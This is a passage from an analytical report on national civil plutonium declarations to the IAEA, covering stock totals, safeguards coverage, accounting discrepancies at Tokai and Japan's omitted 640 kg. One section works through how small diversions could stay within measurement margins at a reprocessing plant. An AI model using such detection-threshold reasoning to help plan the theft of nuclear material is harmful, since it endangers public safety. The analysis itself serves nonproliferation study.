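The five custody figures add up to 378.7 tonnes, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials rounds to 379. Belgium, Germany and Switzerland add almost nothing, and the total leaves out whatever China has separated since its last declaration. Adding the 35.8 tonnes in Japan's note (ii) would count that plutonium twice, because the British and French figures already include it. The total would then be 414.5 tonnes, which is too high by almost 4,500 significant quantities.

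Adding the stocks by owner must give the same total, provided every owner is included. The five states together own 375.95 tonnes. The other 2.8 tonnes or so is the foreign-owned plutonium in Britain and France that does not belong to Japan.

The custody figure is more useful for judging the risk of theft or how much plutonium a government could seize quickly. The ownership figure better measures how much plutonium a country still has to find a use for, which is the concern of the guidelines' paragraph on balancing supply and demand. During 2025, about 1.3 tonnes of Japanese plutonium went from France to Japan as MOX fuel for the Takahama power station. This moved some 160 significant quantities from a nuclear-weapon state to a state without nuclear weapons. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the stock in Japan rose to 9.9 tonnes and the stock abroad fell to 34.5 tonnes, while the total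 Japan owned stayed at 44.4 tonnes.

### Checking one state's entries against another's

Plutonium stored abroad should appear in two declarations, under note (ii) in the owner's and note (i) in the host's. For the end of 2024, Japan reported 35.8 tonnes abroad, while Britain and France together reported 38.55 tonnes of foreign-owned plutonium. These figures are compatible because Japan's is smaller. If it had been larger, either a declaration was wrong or some of the plutonium was in a country other than Britain or France.

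The forms alone allow no closer check, because neither note names the other country. Japan's status report names both countries where its plutonium is held. It lists 21.713 tonnes in Britain, which fits within the British entry of 24.1 tonnes, and 14.079 tonnes in France, which fits within the French entry of 14.45 tonnes. The remainders, about 2.4 tonnes in Britain and 0.4 tonnes in France, belong to other owners. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributes 1.58 tonnes of the British remainder to Italy, which does not take part in the guidelines and so has no declaration to compare.

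Comparing several years can reveal movements that no government has announced. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group that monitors nuclear power, lists Japan's overseas plutonium holdings since 2020 in *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025). Japan's plutonium in France fell by 16 kg during 2023, but France's entry for foreign-owned plutonium rose by 120 kg. Unless France revised its accounts, other customers' plutonium must have increased by about 136 kg, though the French form does not indicate whose it was.

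Agreement between two countries' declarations is only limited evidence that they are correct. Japan's utilities probably get their overseas figures from the companies that store the plutonium, so an error in a company's books would appear in both countries' declarations. Small disagreements may not indicate an error. Japan subtracts plutonium lost to radioactive decay from its overseas holdings, which reduced its figure for Britain by 92 kg between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, but the standard form does not require the country storing the plutonium to do the same.

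The check is impossible for Germany, which enters an asterisk instead of figures for notes (i) and (ii). Germany explains that all nuclear material is the property of the European Union under the Euratom Treaty, so data on "German" plutonium abroad are not available. This explanation seems incomplete, because France is bound by the same treaty and fills in both notes. The missing figures matter little now, since the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts Germany's plutonium abroad at less than a tonne.

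The lack of a German figure for plutonium held abroad left a large gap in the early declarations. For the end of 1996, Germany declared 4.9 tonnes at home, while the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it owned about 21 tonnes. Britain and France declared 33.8 tonnes of foreign-owned plutonium that year. Japan's 15.1 tonnes abroad accounted for less than half of this, and the declarations did not show how much of the rest was German.

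### What the forms leave out

Japan publishes a status report that it describes as more detailed than the guidelines require. It has issued the report every year since 1994, before the guidelines existed. The latest edition, published on 5 August 2026, covers the end of 2025. An appendix reproduces the entries for both forms, so readers can compare the two formats for the same plutonium.

Annex B omits isotopic composition, but Japan's report gives the combined weight of plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, the two isotopes that fission easily. They make up 6,637 of the 9,911 kg in Japan, or 67%. This is well below the 90% mark for weapon-grade plutonium, although small batches could have a higher share than the average. In the 113 kg at research facilities, for example, the share is about 80%.

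The status report also gives more detail about where the plutonium is. Line 3 of Japan's Annex B gives only the country's total in finished products, which was 2.8 tonnes at the end of 2025. The status report breaks down the fuel at power reactors by company, with 1,283 kg at Kansai Electric, 213 kg at Chubu Electric and 205 kg at Tokyo Electric. It gives less detail about reprocessing plants. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, published by CNIC, Matsukubo criticises the government for combining the stock figures of the country's two reprocessing operators, which it used to list separately for each facility and process. He expects the figures to become even less clear if the large plant at Rokkasho starts operating.

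The forms leave out flows, so a country that separated five tonnes during the year and loaded five tonnes into reactors would report the same stock as one that did neither. Japan's report gives the amounts separated, put into fuel fabrication and loaded into reactors, all of which were zero in 2025. It also itemizes small changes in the accounts. The stock at the reprocessing plants fell by about 4 kg, of which 0.5 kg was radioactive decay and 3.2 kg was "material unaccounted for", the difference between the book inventory and the measured inventory. Measurement error or powder or liquid stuck to the equipment can cause such a difference. The 3.2 kg is less than half a significant quantity and is too small to show in the rounded figures on Annex B.

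The guidelines do not require footnotes, but the United States uses them to explain some of the changes in its declared holdings. By the end of 2022, it had disposed of 4.7 tonnes of surplus plutonium as waste after safeguards on the material had ended. By the end of 2024, the total was 5.3 tonnes. Without the footnote, a reader could not tell whether plutonium removed from the declaration had gone into a reactor or a waste repository.

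Military plutonium is a much larger omission. World Nuclear News' *US details plutonium stocks* reports an official US inventory for 2009 of more than 95 tonnes at nine sites. The United States declared 49.4 tonnes for 2024, about half as much. Annex B also does not distinguish safeguarded from unsafeguarded plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts only about 146 of the 379 declared tonnes as under IAEA or Euratom safeguards.

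## Who checks the declared figures

No outside body is responsible for checking the declarations. The IAEA only circulates the yearly figures, and no procedure requires it to compare them with its own records or say whether they are correct. In that sense every declaration is unverified, including those of states whose plutonium the IAEA inspects closely.

Inspectors work from confidential accounting reports on individual plants, not from the declarations. A state sends these reports to the IAEA or Euratom under its safeguards agreement, and inspectors compare them with the operator's records and with the plutonium itself. The reports are far more detailed than a declaration, which for Britain fits on two short forms. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, Britain's reports to the IAEA for that year numbered more than a thousand and contained about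 500,000 lines of data.

A false declaration about safeguarded plutonium would conflict with the inspectors' records. The guidelines do not call for inspectors to look for such conflicts or report any they notice. Where inspectors have no access to the plutonium, the accuracy of the declared figure depends entirely on the government's accounting and honesty.

### Inspection from country to country

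Japan's plutonium gets the fullest inspection of any large stock. All nuclear material in Japan is under IAEA safeguards, and Japan has accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Japan's Cabinet Office says the IAEA reported in June 2026 that it had found no sign in 2025 of diversion of declared material or of undeclared material or activities. This conclusion is about diversion and does not certify the 9.9 tonnes that Japan declared holding at home. It supports the figure indirectly, because inspectors with access to all the plutonium there would probably notice if a tonne of it did not exist. The conclusion does not cover the 34.5 tonnes that Japan owns in Britain and France.

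Germany and Belgium are under both IAEA and Euratom safeguards, and Switzerland is under IAEA safeguards. The three states now hold so little separated plutonium that an error in their figures would hardly affect the world total.

Euratom inspects the civil plutonium in France. Carlson and colleagues regard this as equivalent to IAEA safeguards when the aim is to bring civil stocks under international inspection. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, not the French government, though France can still withdraw material for defence.

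Euratom and the IAEA once both inspected nuclear sites in Britain. According to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017), Euratom carried out inspections in three weeks out of every four at sites like Sellafield, where Britain keeps its plutonium. Euratom made about 220 inspections across the country in 2014. The IAEA inspected some British sites, including the parts of Sellafield that held separated plutonium. The factsheet describes verification by international inspectors, independent of the country concerned, as a fundamental principle.

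Since Britain left Euratom, its own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has run the domestic safeguards system. It made 20 safeguards inspections in 2025 and asked operators for improvements after two of them. The IAEA made 31, at four facilities on two sites. By the standard in the 2017 factsheet, only the IAEA's inspections count as independent verification. Under Britain's new voluntary-offer agreement, the IAEA still applies safeguards only at the facilities it selects, and Britain can withdraw material from safeguards for national security reasons if it notifies the IAEA. Before Britain left Euratom, Carlson and colleagues had warned that making plutonium eligible for inspection would not be enough, and said that the IAEA should actually apply safeguards to it.

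Russia and the United States have allowed only very limited IAEA monitoring of their civil nuclear activities, as Carlson and colleagues reported in 2018. Both had promised in a bilateral agreement to let the IAEA monitor the disposal of surplus weapon plutonium, but Russia withdrew from the agreement in October 2016.

Much of the American stock would be hard to inspect even with the government's consent, because it is probably still in weapon components whose shape and composition are secret. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) describes how American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed a technique that shows an inspector whether a closed canister contains more than a set amount of weapon-grade plutonium, while blocking every other measurement that could reveal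 the design. An inspector could use it to confirm that declared components contain plutonium, but could not calculate an exact national total from a minimum amount per canister.

Russia has a different difficulty, because a reprocessing plant there has run for decades. The IAEA can check the design of a new plant and install its own instruments before builders pour concrete around the pipes, but radiation has already closed off some areas of an old one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials expects that inspectors at an old plant would have to compromise.

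China also has a voluntary-offer agreement, but Carlson and colleagues listed its small demonstration reprocessing plant among the activities for which it had not yet accepted IAEA monitoring. China's last declared stock, for the end of 2016, was only 40.9 kg, or about five significant quantities.

### How much of the declared stock is under safeguards

The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts about 146 of the 379 tonnes declared for the end of 2024 as under IAEA or Euratom safeguards. The other 232 tonnes were not, although the governments had accepted various obligations not to use this material for military purposes. The panel's summary does not break down the two totals, but the national figures add up to nearly the same amounts.

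| Plutonium at the end of 2024 (tonnes) | Under safeguards | Not under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| In France, all owners | 113.7 | |
| In Britain, foreign-owned | 24.1 | |
| In Japan | 8.6 | |
| In Britain, British-owned | | 116.8 |
| In Russia | | 66.1 |
| In the United States | | 49.4 |
| Total | 146.4 | 232.3 |

Other work by the International Panel on Fissile Materials confirms that it counts British-owned plutonium as outside safeguards. The British entry in the panel's *Countries* notes that this plutonium is no longer under Euratom safeguards now that Britain has left the European Union. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), also by the panel, treats highly enriched uranium (HEU) the same way, listing British civil HEU as outside safeguards and French civil HEU as under Euratom safeguards. Foreign-owned plutonium in Britain probably counts as safeguarded because of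 Britain's nuclear cooperation agreements with Japan and Euratom, under which the British regulator reports separately.

The panel's estimate that 146 tonnes are under IAEA safeguards is probably too low. Britain and the IAEA have agreed that the agency will inspect a large Sellafield store once a new plant for repackaging plutonium opens in 2028. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says the aim is to "retain the current quantity" of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards while operators move the cans. Some plutonium at Sellafield must therefore be under IAEA safeguards already, as it was in 2017. The regulator does not give the amount, and part or all of it could be foreign-owned plutonium already counted in the 146 tonnes. The safeguarded share of the world total would be 39% if the IAEA safeguarded none of the British-owned stock, and almost 70% if it safeguarded all of it. Uncertainty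 about Britain's inspection arrangements affects the estimate more than the whole Russian stock does.

Most of the recent increase in declared plutonium has been in places open to international inspectors, mainly France. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2021 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2023) counted 360 tonnes at the end of 2021, of which 130 were under safeguards. By the end of 2024, the declared total had grown by 19 tonnes and the safeguarded part by about 16.

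### How an operator arrives at a figure

All these totals, inspected or not, start with an operator's accounts. The main test of those accounts is the material unaccounted for, or MUF, the difference between the book inventory and the measured one. The formula in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* is equivalent to:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

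A positive result means the operator found less plutonium than the books show. In a store of sealed cans or finished fuel assemblies, staff can count the items, so the result should be zero, and any other number needs investigation. In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, measurement error and material stuck in the equipment affect every balance, so the operator expects a nonzero result.

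The 3.2 kg that Japan's reprocessing plants could not account for in 2025 was a result of this kind. At the fuel fabrication plant, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, the operator found 0.5 kg more than its books showed. Either a measurement was wrong or material that had been stuck in the equipment came loose. Japan separated no plutonium and made no fuel that year, so these differences occur even when plants are idle.

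At a busy plant the differences can be much larger. Japan's unfinished plant at Rokkasho could separate up to 8 tonnes a year, according to Carlson and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that the combined uncertainty of its measurements is 1% of the plutonium that passes through. The margin for a year is then:

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, the operator must set the alarm threshold for its annual accounts at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg, to keep false alarms to 5%. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for some 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

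Balancing the accounts more often makes a quick theft easier to detect. In one month the plant would separate about 667 kg, and the margin at 1% would be under 7 kg. A loss of 8 kg within that month would set off the alarm about one time in three. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5% rate of false alarms, there is nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm. A patient thief could also take less than 1 kg a month, which is well within the margin. An instrument that always reads slightly low has the same error every month, so the errors add up over the year instead of averaging out. Inspectors at large plants therefore use seals, cameras and their own samples as well as the accounts.

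The 1% applies to material flowing through a plant, not to a national stock. Nearly all the plutonium in Britain is in product stores, where checks mainly involve counting containers and examining their seals. A 1% error in that stock would be 1.4 tonnes, far more than should ever go unaccounted for in such a store. The weak point is the original measurement, made when the operator filled each can, because every later declaration repeats it.

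### Discrepancies at Tokai

The gaps in a plant's accounts can be large, as they were at Tokai, a Japanese nuclear site north-east of Tokyo. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a US campaign group, asked the State Department to seek the closure of a fuel plant there because 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, enough for nine bombs according to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that Japanese officials had confirmed the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. A spokesman for the plant's operator admitted that the company had never expected so much to stay in the production line.

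The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The expected amount came from calculations of how much plutonium had formed in the fuel. By April the science ministry had cut the unexplained part to 59 kg and attributed the original figure to a computational error. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) gives the breakdown:

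| Plutonium missing from the Tokai total | kg |
|---|---|
| In highly radioactive liquid waste, some of it since turned into glass | 106 |
| Lost to radioactive decay in storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The unexplained 59 kg equals more than seven significant quantities. It was about 0.9% of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium the plant had extracted in those years. That share is close to the 1% in the illustration above, although the Tokai gap built up over a quarter of a century and includes errors in the calculations for the spent fuel.

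The IAEA had known about part of the problem for years. It had inspected the plant since 1977, and in 1996 it reached an agreement with Japan to take random samples of the liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the samples differed from the operator's declarations and that the agency passed the results to the Japanese authorities in 1998. The agency, the authorities and the operator then worked on better measurement techniques. In 2003 the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. Its inspectors had found the errors by taking their own measurements, which readers of a declaration cannot do. The government announced the shortfall almost five years after the agency reported the results to Japan.

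### Japan's missing 640 kg

The best-documented error in the declarations involved 640 kg of plutonium in Japan and was not a measurement error. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014), operators loaded fresh MOX fuel containing the plutonium into the third reactor at the Genkai power station in March 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident. The reactor did not run during the next two years, and the fuel stayed in the core, unirradiated, until the operator removed it in March 2013.

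Japan left some of the plutonium in fresh MOX fuel at power stations out of its declarations for the end of 2011 and the end of 2012, which it submitted in 2012 and 2013. It reported 959 kg, when the true figure was about 1,600 kg. The omitted plutonium equalled 80 significant quantities, or about 6% of all the separated plutonium in Japan at the end of 2012.

An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that compiled the figures, argued that fuel in a reactor was exempt from reporting, according to The Japan Times' *Japan failed to report 640 kg of nuclear fuel to IAEA* (2014). The commission reasoned that such fuel was already "being used", as The Japan Times (2014) later summarised it. Experts called leaving the fuel out inappropriate because the plutonium was as usable in a weapon as before. The text of the guidelines supports the experts, since it covers plutonium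 in unirradiated MOX fuel and makes no exception for fuel in a reactor.

Masafumi Takubo, a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, found the discrepancy and published it on Kakujoho, a website about nuclear issues. Public information was enough to find it. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2013) had reported that 640 kg of plutonium was loaded into reactors in 2011, and a reader who knew that the Genkai reactor had not restarted could work out that this fuel was still fresh. Delivery records also allow a check. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *MOX fuel in Japan* (2014) used public records to add up the MOX fuel Japan received between 1999 and 2013, which contained 4,390 kg of plutonium. Reactors had irradiated 1,888 kg of it, so about 2,500 kg, including the 640 kg, had to be in Japan as fresh fuel.

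Japan corrected the error in its September 2014 report. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014), the reported stock in Japan rose by 1,538 kg during 2013, made up of 901 kg in newly delivered fuel and the restored 640 kg, less 3 kg of processing losses. Anyone who compared the two published totals without reading the explanation would have overestimated the real increase by about 70%. Japan has since reworded its form. In the latest report from Japan's Cabinet Office, the line for finished products expressly includes fuel "loaded into a reactor core prior to use".

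All the plutonium in Japan remained under IAEA safeguards, so the 640 kg was missing only from the public figures. The IAEA's inspections did not prevent the error in Japan's declaration.

### What an unchecked figure is worth

Without checks, an honest declaration looks the same as a dishonest one. A government could hide a tonne of plutonium by leaving it out of its declared total. The problem is greatest in Russia and the United States, which together declare 115.5 tonnes, have nuclear weapons programmes and admit few inspectors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials observes that the parties to virtually all treaties on nuclear weapons have considered agreed verification essential to trust.

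The US government was more sceptical of verification itself in 2006, when it proposed a treaty that would ban the production of plutonium and HEU for weapons but include no international inspection. Its delegation argued that even very extensive inspection would not give high confidence that states were complying, and could expose national secrets. The argument has some merit for a large reprocessing plant, where annual accounts alone could not rule out the loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium. Inspection could still be a valuable check on a declaration, because inspectors who can count cans and take samples would have a good chance of discovering that a declared stock was wrong by several tonnes, the size of error that would matter most to other governments.

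Defenders of unchecked figures can reply that publishing them lets outsiders challenge them. Takubo, for example, showed that Japan's published figure was wrong, and the government changed it within a few months. Smaller questions have had results too. Japan's inventory for 2004 included a table showing that 13 kg had disappeared in processing at two plants, but it did not indicate how much of this was unaccounted for. A Japanese citizens' group asked for an explanation, and the operator eventually supplied a breakdown in response to inquiries from Nobuto Hosaka, a member of parliament, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Data*. Japan's yearly report now includes such a breakdown.

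Whether outsiders can check a declaration depends on how much else the country publishes. To find the 640 kg missing from Japan's declaration, Takubo needed to know how much fuel had been loaded into reactors and which reactors were running. The standard form contains neither. If Japan had published only the four lines of its declaration, the omission might have gone unnoticed. Russia declares 66.1 tonnes but publishes no comparable record of how much plutonium its plants separated or its reactors used, so an outsider would find a 640 kg error there very hard to detect. Most of the known errors are Japanese, but this is weak evidence that Japan's accounts are worse than other countries', because Japan publishes more figures and has citizens' groups and members of parliament who read them.

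A false figure could also cause trouble for a government much later. If Russia or the United States admitted inspectors to its civil stocks, the inspectors could compare the plutonium and the plants' operating records with decades of declarations. A government that had understated its stock would have to explain the surplus or falsify the records of every plant involved to match its annual declarations. A government that thinks such inspections are likely therefore has some reason to be accurate now.

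## The reporting record since 1998 and its effects

Outsiders can easily check whether a government has published a declaration, though they can seldom tell whether its figures are right. The eight participants other than China have nearly always published theirs. The first declarations gave stocks for 1996, so each of the eight should have made 29 for the years through 2024, or 232 in total. Based on the IAEA's list of circulars and the yearly summaries of the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), only three appear to be missing: Russia's for 1997 and the United States' for 2019 and 2023.

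### Late declarations

Eight of the nine governments had supplied figures by the time the IAEA published the guidelines in March 1998. Russia followed in September, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), but its figures were for 1 July 1996, more than two years earlier. The American figures for 1997 arrived in September 1999, more than 20 months after the date they covered. In 2005 ISIS called the system "a mature program" with timely submissions, although its own table showed that the American declaration for 2003 had only just arrived.

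The United States has remained the least punctual of the eight. In a good year its note is dated September or October, nine or ten months after the end of the year it covers. The figures for 1999 and 2017 took about 20 months, and those for at least five other years took between 14 and 17. The declaration for 2023 is missing, but the one for 2024 includes some of the 2023 figures. The US government still treats the declarations as an obligation of some kind. In a 2019 note that the IAEA circulated, the American mission in Vienna wrote that its report "fulfills the commitment" for 2018.

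Switzerland, which has almost no civil plutonium to declare, reports the fastest. It dated its note for the end of 2015 a week later, on 7 January 2016. Belgium has four times sent two years of figures together, most recently in 2014, but has filed every spring since. Russia has kept filing during its war in Ukraine, as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Russian Federation* (2024) shows.

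Some declarations look late because the IAEA is slow to post them. In March 2025 the International Panel on Fissile Materials listed the British declaration for 2023 as missing. Britain had sent it in September 2024, but the IAEA didn't put it online until June 2025. The figures were also available on the British regulator's website.

### Blank entries and extra figures

The forms were often incomplete, mostly in the notes on foreign-owned plutonium and plutonium held abroad. Germany has never filled in either note. Belgium left the entry for foreign-owned plutonium blank in every declaration from 1996 to 2003, so readers could not tell how much of the roughly two to three tonnes it had in fuel fabrication was Belgian. Belgium's entries later improved. According to IPFM's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA*, Belgium reported no foreign plutonium for 2017 and corrected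 its entry for 2016 from "less than 50 kg" to none.

Switzerland usually did not declare its separated plutonium held abroad. It reported that the spent fuel it had sent abroad for reprocessing contained six tonnes of plutonium at the end of 1996, but added that this plutonium might still be in the fuel or already separated. Its separated plutonium abroad could therefore have been between zero and six tonnes (750 significant quantities). For years, Russia gave no separate figures for plutonium in fuel fabrication or for foreign-owned plutonium. From 2000, however, it reported 0.0006 tonnes (600 grams) of plutonium abroad, on a form where amounts are rounded to the nearest 100 kg.

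These blanks do not affect the world total, but they hide who has to find a use for the material.

Britain, France and Germany still add figures for their civil HEU, which the guidelines do not require. For the end of 2024, France declared 5,363 kg, Germany about 1,380 kg and Britain 637 kg. Some of this was in spent fuel; the unirradiated part was 3,749 kg in France and 501 kg in Britain.

These amounts are tiny compared with the 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU that the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates exist worldwide, most of it in weapons or available for them. But the voluntary figures show changes that outsiders might otherwise have missed. Britain's civil HEU fell by almost half between 2017 and 2024. France's unirradiated HEU rose by 390 kg in 2017, and IPFM thinks the addition was probably Russian material at a French company that makes fuel for a German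 research reactor.

### Holders outside the group

No other country has joined the original nine. The most important non-participant is India. IPFM estimates that India owns about 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, slightly more than Japan now has on its territory. India uses it in the fuel of its first breeder reactor, and only 0.4 tonnes of it are under IAEA safeguards. The other non-participants on ISIS's list are Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

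ISIS did not explain why they stayed out, and the likely reasons differ. The participants describe the guidelines as part of how they carry out the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never joined. India also still makes plutonium for weapons, so publishing an official civil figure would reveal something to its rivals about how it divides its plutonium between civil and military use.

The four European countries have less to conceal or report. For example, Britain's declaration already includes Italy's 1.58 tonnes held there as foreign-owned plutonium. Small stocks cannot fully explain why they have not joined, since Switzerland joined with about 100 kg at home. The 1992 invitations may matter more, because they led to talks among the countries with the largest stocks, and the resulting guidelines have no procedure for admitting others.

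India's absence leaves a smaller gap than Russia's reservation about former military plutonium. IPFM estimates that about 430 tonnes of the world's separated plutonium are not directly available for weapons, and the declarations for 2024 cover 379 tonnes of that total. India accounts for about 10 tonnes of the remainder, and another 40 tonnes are Russian plutonium that Moscow undertook not to use in weapons but has not transferred to its civil programme.

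### Stocks since 1996

The table shows how much plutonium each country owned, wherever it was stored. The figures for 1996 and 2003 come from the declarations that ISIS tabulated, and the later ones from IPFM's summaries. Russia's first figure is for July 1996.

| Plutonium by owner, 31 December (tonnes) | 1996 | 2003 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 51.9 | 74.6 | 113.1 | 116.8 |
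| France | 35.6 | 48.1 | 65.4 | 99.25 |
| Russia | 28.1 | 38.2 | 59.0 | 66.1 |
| United States | 45.0 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 20.1 | 40.6 | 47.3 | 44.4 |
| Others | about 25 | about 33 | about 2 | about 3 |
| Total | about 206 | about 279 | about 336 | about 379 |

The declared total of civil plutonium has grown by more than 80%, although the guidelines call for balancing supply and demand. It rose by about 10 tonnes a year until 2003, 4 tonnes a year from then until 2017, and 6 tonnes a year after that.

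Growth has picked up again mainly because of France. The plutonium it owns increased by almost 34 tonnes between 2017 and 2024, which is more than 4,200 significant quantities and about four-fifths of the net increase worldwide. France owned 65.4 tonnes in 2017, the same amount it held on its territory in 1996. Nearly half of the 1996 amount belonged to foreign customers, so a reader who confused the two measures would conclude that the French stock had not grown in those two decades.

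The forms suggest that the plutonium is accumulating mostly in finished products, mainly fresh MOX fuel. The plutonium in these products rose from 13.2 tonnes in 2003 to 39.1 tonnes in 2023, which is most of the increase in plutonium held in France over those twenty years. France has evidently been turning plutonium into fuel products faster than reactors have been using them, but the forms do not give the reason.

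Germany, by contrast, reduced its domestic stock of civil plutonium from 12.5 tonnes in 2003 to none at the end of 2017. It was giving up nuclear power, so it had a strong reason of its own to get rid of the material while it still had reactors that could burn it.

### Looking for effects on policy

Publication has clearly improved the figures. After an outsider pointed out that Japan had omitted 640 kg, Japan restored it. It is much harder to find evidence that publication has affected the stocks themselves. A decision that follows a declaration may have nothing to do with it, and the most convincing evidence would be a government's statement that it acted because of the published figures or other countries' reaction to them. Little of the openness in Britain or Japan can be attributed to the guidelines, because both countries had begun publishing before 1997.

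Japan offers the best case that reporting has had an effect. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission declared a policy in July 2018 of reducing the country's plutonium stock. It also asked the power companies and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state research body, to publish annual plans for using plutonium. Because Japan publishes its total every summer, it can expect people at home and abroad to check whether the stock is falling. The Cabinet Office says it publishes the figures partly to win public understanding in both places. But it does not say what prompted the policy, and Japan already had a principle of not holding plutonium without a specific purpose.

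| Japan's plutonium, 31 December (tonnes) | In Japan | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.6 | 36.7 | 47.3 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 36.7 | 45.7 |
| 2019 | 8.9 | 36.6 | 45.5 |
| 2020 | 8.9 | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| 2023 | 8.7 | 35.8 | 44.5 |
| 2025 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 44.4 |

The stock has fallen by 2.9 tonnes since the end of 2017, but more than half of that drop came in 2018. IPFM's *2018 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2019) shows a drop of 1.6 tonnes that year, all of it in Japan, presumably because reactors there burned MOX fuel. The power companies must have ordered that fuel well before July, so the new policy can hardly have caused the drop.

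Progress afterwards was slow. Japan's total fell by only 0.2 tonnes in 2019 (IPFM, *2019 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to the IAEA*, 2020), then rose by 0.6 tonnes in 2020 (IPFM, *2020 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to the IAEA*, 2021). All of the increase was in Britain, perhaps because Japanese customers received credit there for fuel reprocessed earlier. No Japanese reactor began burning new MOX fuel in 2024 or 2025.

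The policy's larger effect may have been to discourage new separation, but nobody can test that while the large plant at Rokkasho is unfinished. At its full capacity of 8 tonnes a year, Rokkasho could undo the reduction since 2017 in less than five months.

In Britain, it is easier to see that reporting did not cause the stock to level off. Britain published rising figures for more than three decades without changing course before it ended reprocessing in 2022. Its own stock has since stayed close to 117 tonnes. Reprocessing ended because foreign customers had stopped placing orders and the old reactors whose fuel was hard to store had all shut down.

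In January 2025 the UK government instructed the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for Sellafield, to immobilise the whole civil stock by locking the plutonium into a stable solid for disposal. *UK achieves first plutonium milestone*, published by the British engineering institute BINDT, quotes Sellafield's chief executive, Euan Hutton, who calls the stockpile the world's largest and says the work will take decades. He gives the hazard of the material and the legacy of reprocessing as reasons for the work. The decision fits the guidelines, which accept permanent disposal as an alternative to use, but the government would have had to decide what to do with 117 tonnes of unwanted plutonium in ageing stores even if it had kept the figure secret.

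Some countries have given up small stocks for reasons that have little to do with the declarations. Switzerland declared "less than 50 kg" for 2015 and less than 2 kg for 2016. In between, it shipped about 20 kg to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' blog. Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden also sent plutonium there between 2009 and 2016. An American programme to collect vulnerable material led to these transfers, and Italy and Sweden took part although they had never made a declaration.

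### Surplus weapon plutonium

American and Russian policy has moved away from disposal, and the declarations have not prevented this shift. In 2000 the two governments agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes each of weapon plutonium. Russia suspended its part of the agreement in October 2016, and a law of October 2025 ended it. IPFM's *Archive* of documents on plutonium lists both the suspension and the law. Russia has since fuelled its breeder reactors with civil plutonium instead of the weapon-grade plutonium planned under the agreement.

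Russia is also expanding its capacity to separate plutonium. IPFM's *Reprocessing line in Zheleznogorsk begins operations* describes a line in Siberia that started up in July 2025 and will eventually treat 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At roughly 10 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel, the line would separate about 2 tonnes a year, whereas Russia's declared stock grew by 1.2 tonnes in 2024.

The United States had planned to mix its surplus plutonium with a material that makes it hard to recover and bury the mixture as waste, but it cancelled this "dilute and dispose" programme in May 2025. That October the Department of Energy offered industry 19.7 tonnes, about 40% of the declared American stock. It has since opened negotiations with five companies that would make the plutonium into reactor fuel or use it in research. If the companies succeed, American declarations will show plutonium moving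 from the "held elsewhere" line to fuel fabrication.

France has gone further and said that it will use plutonium from weapons it dismantled in the 1990s to make new weapons if necessary. This would not breach the guidelines as long as France never designated that plutonium as surplus. The declarations make some of these reversals easier to follow, but they gave no government a reason to avoid such reversals.

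### China's use of the Japanese figure

In 2026 Japan's published total was used against it in a political dispute. Relations with China had deteriorated after Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister in late 2025 and declined to confirm that the country would keep its three non-nuclear principles of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into Japan. A senior official in her office then said that Japan should have nuclear weapons. *China accuses Japan of rising nuclear ambitions under its right-leaning government* (Ng, 2026) describes Beijing's criticism in January as part of a campaign that also included export bans and a trade investigation.

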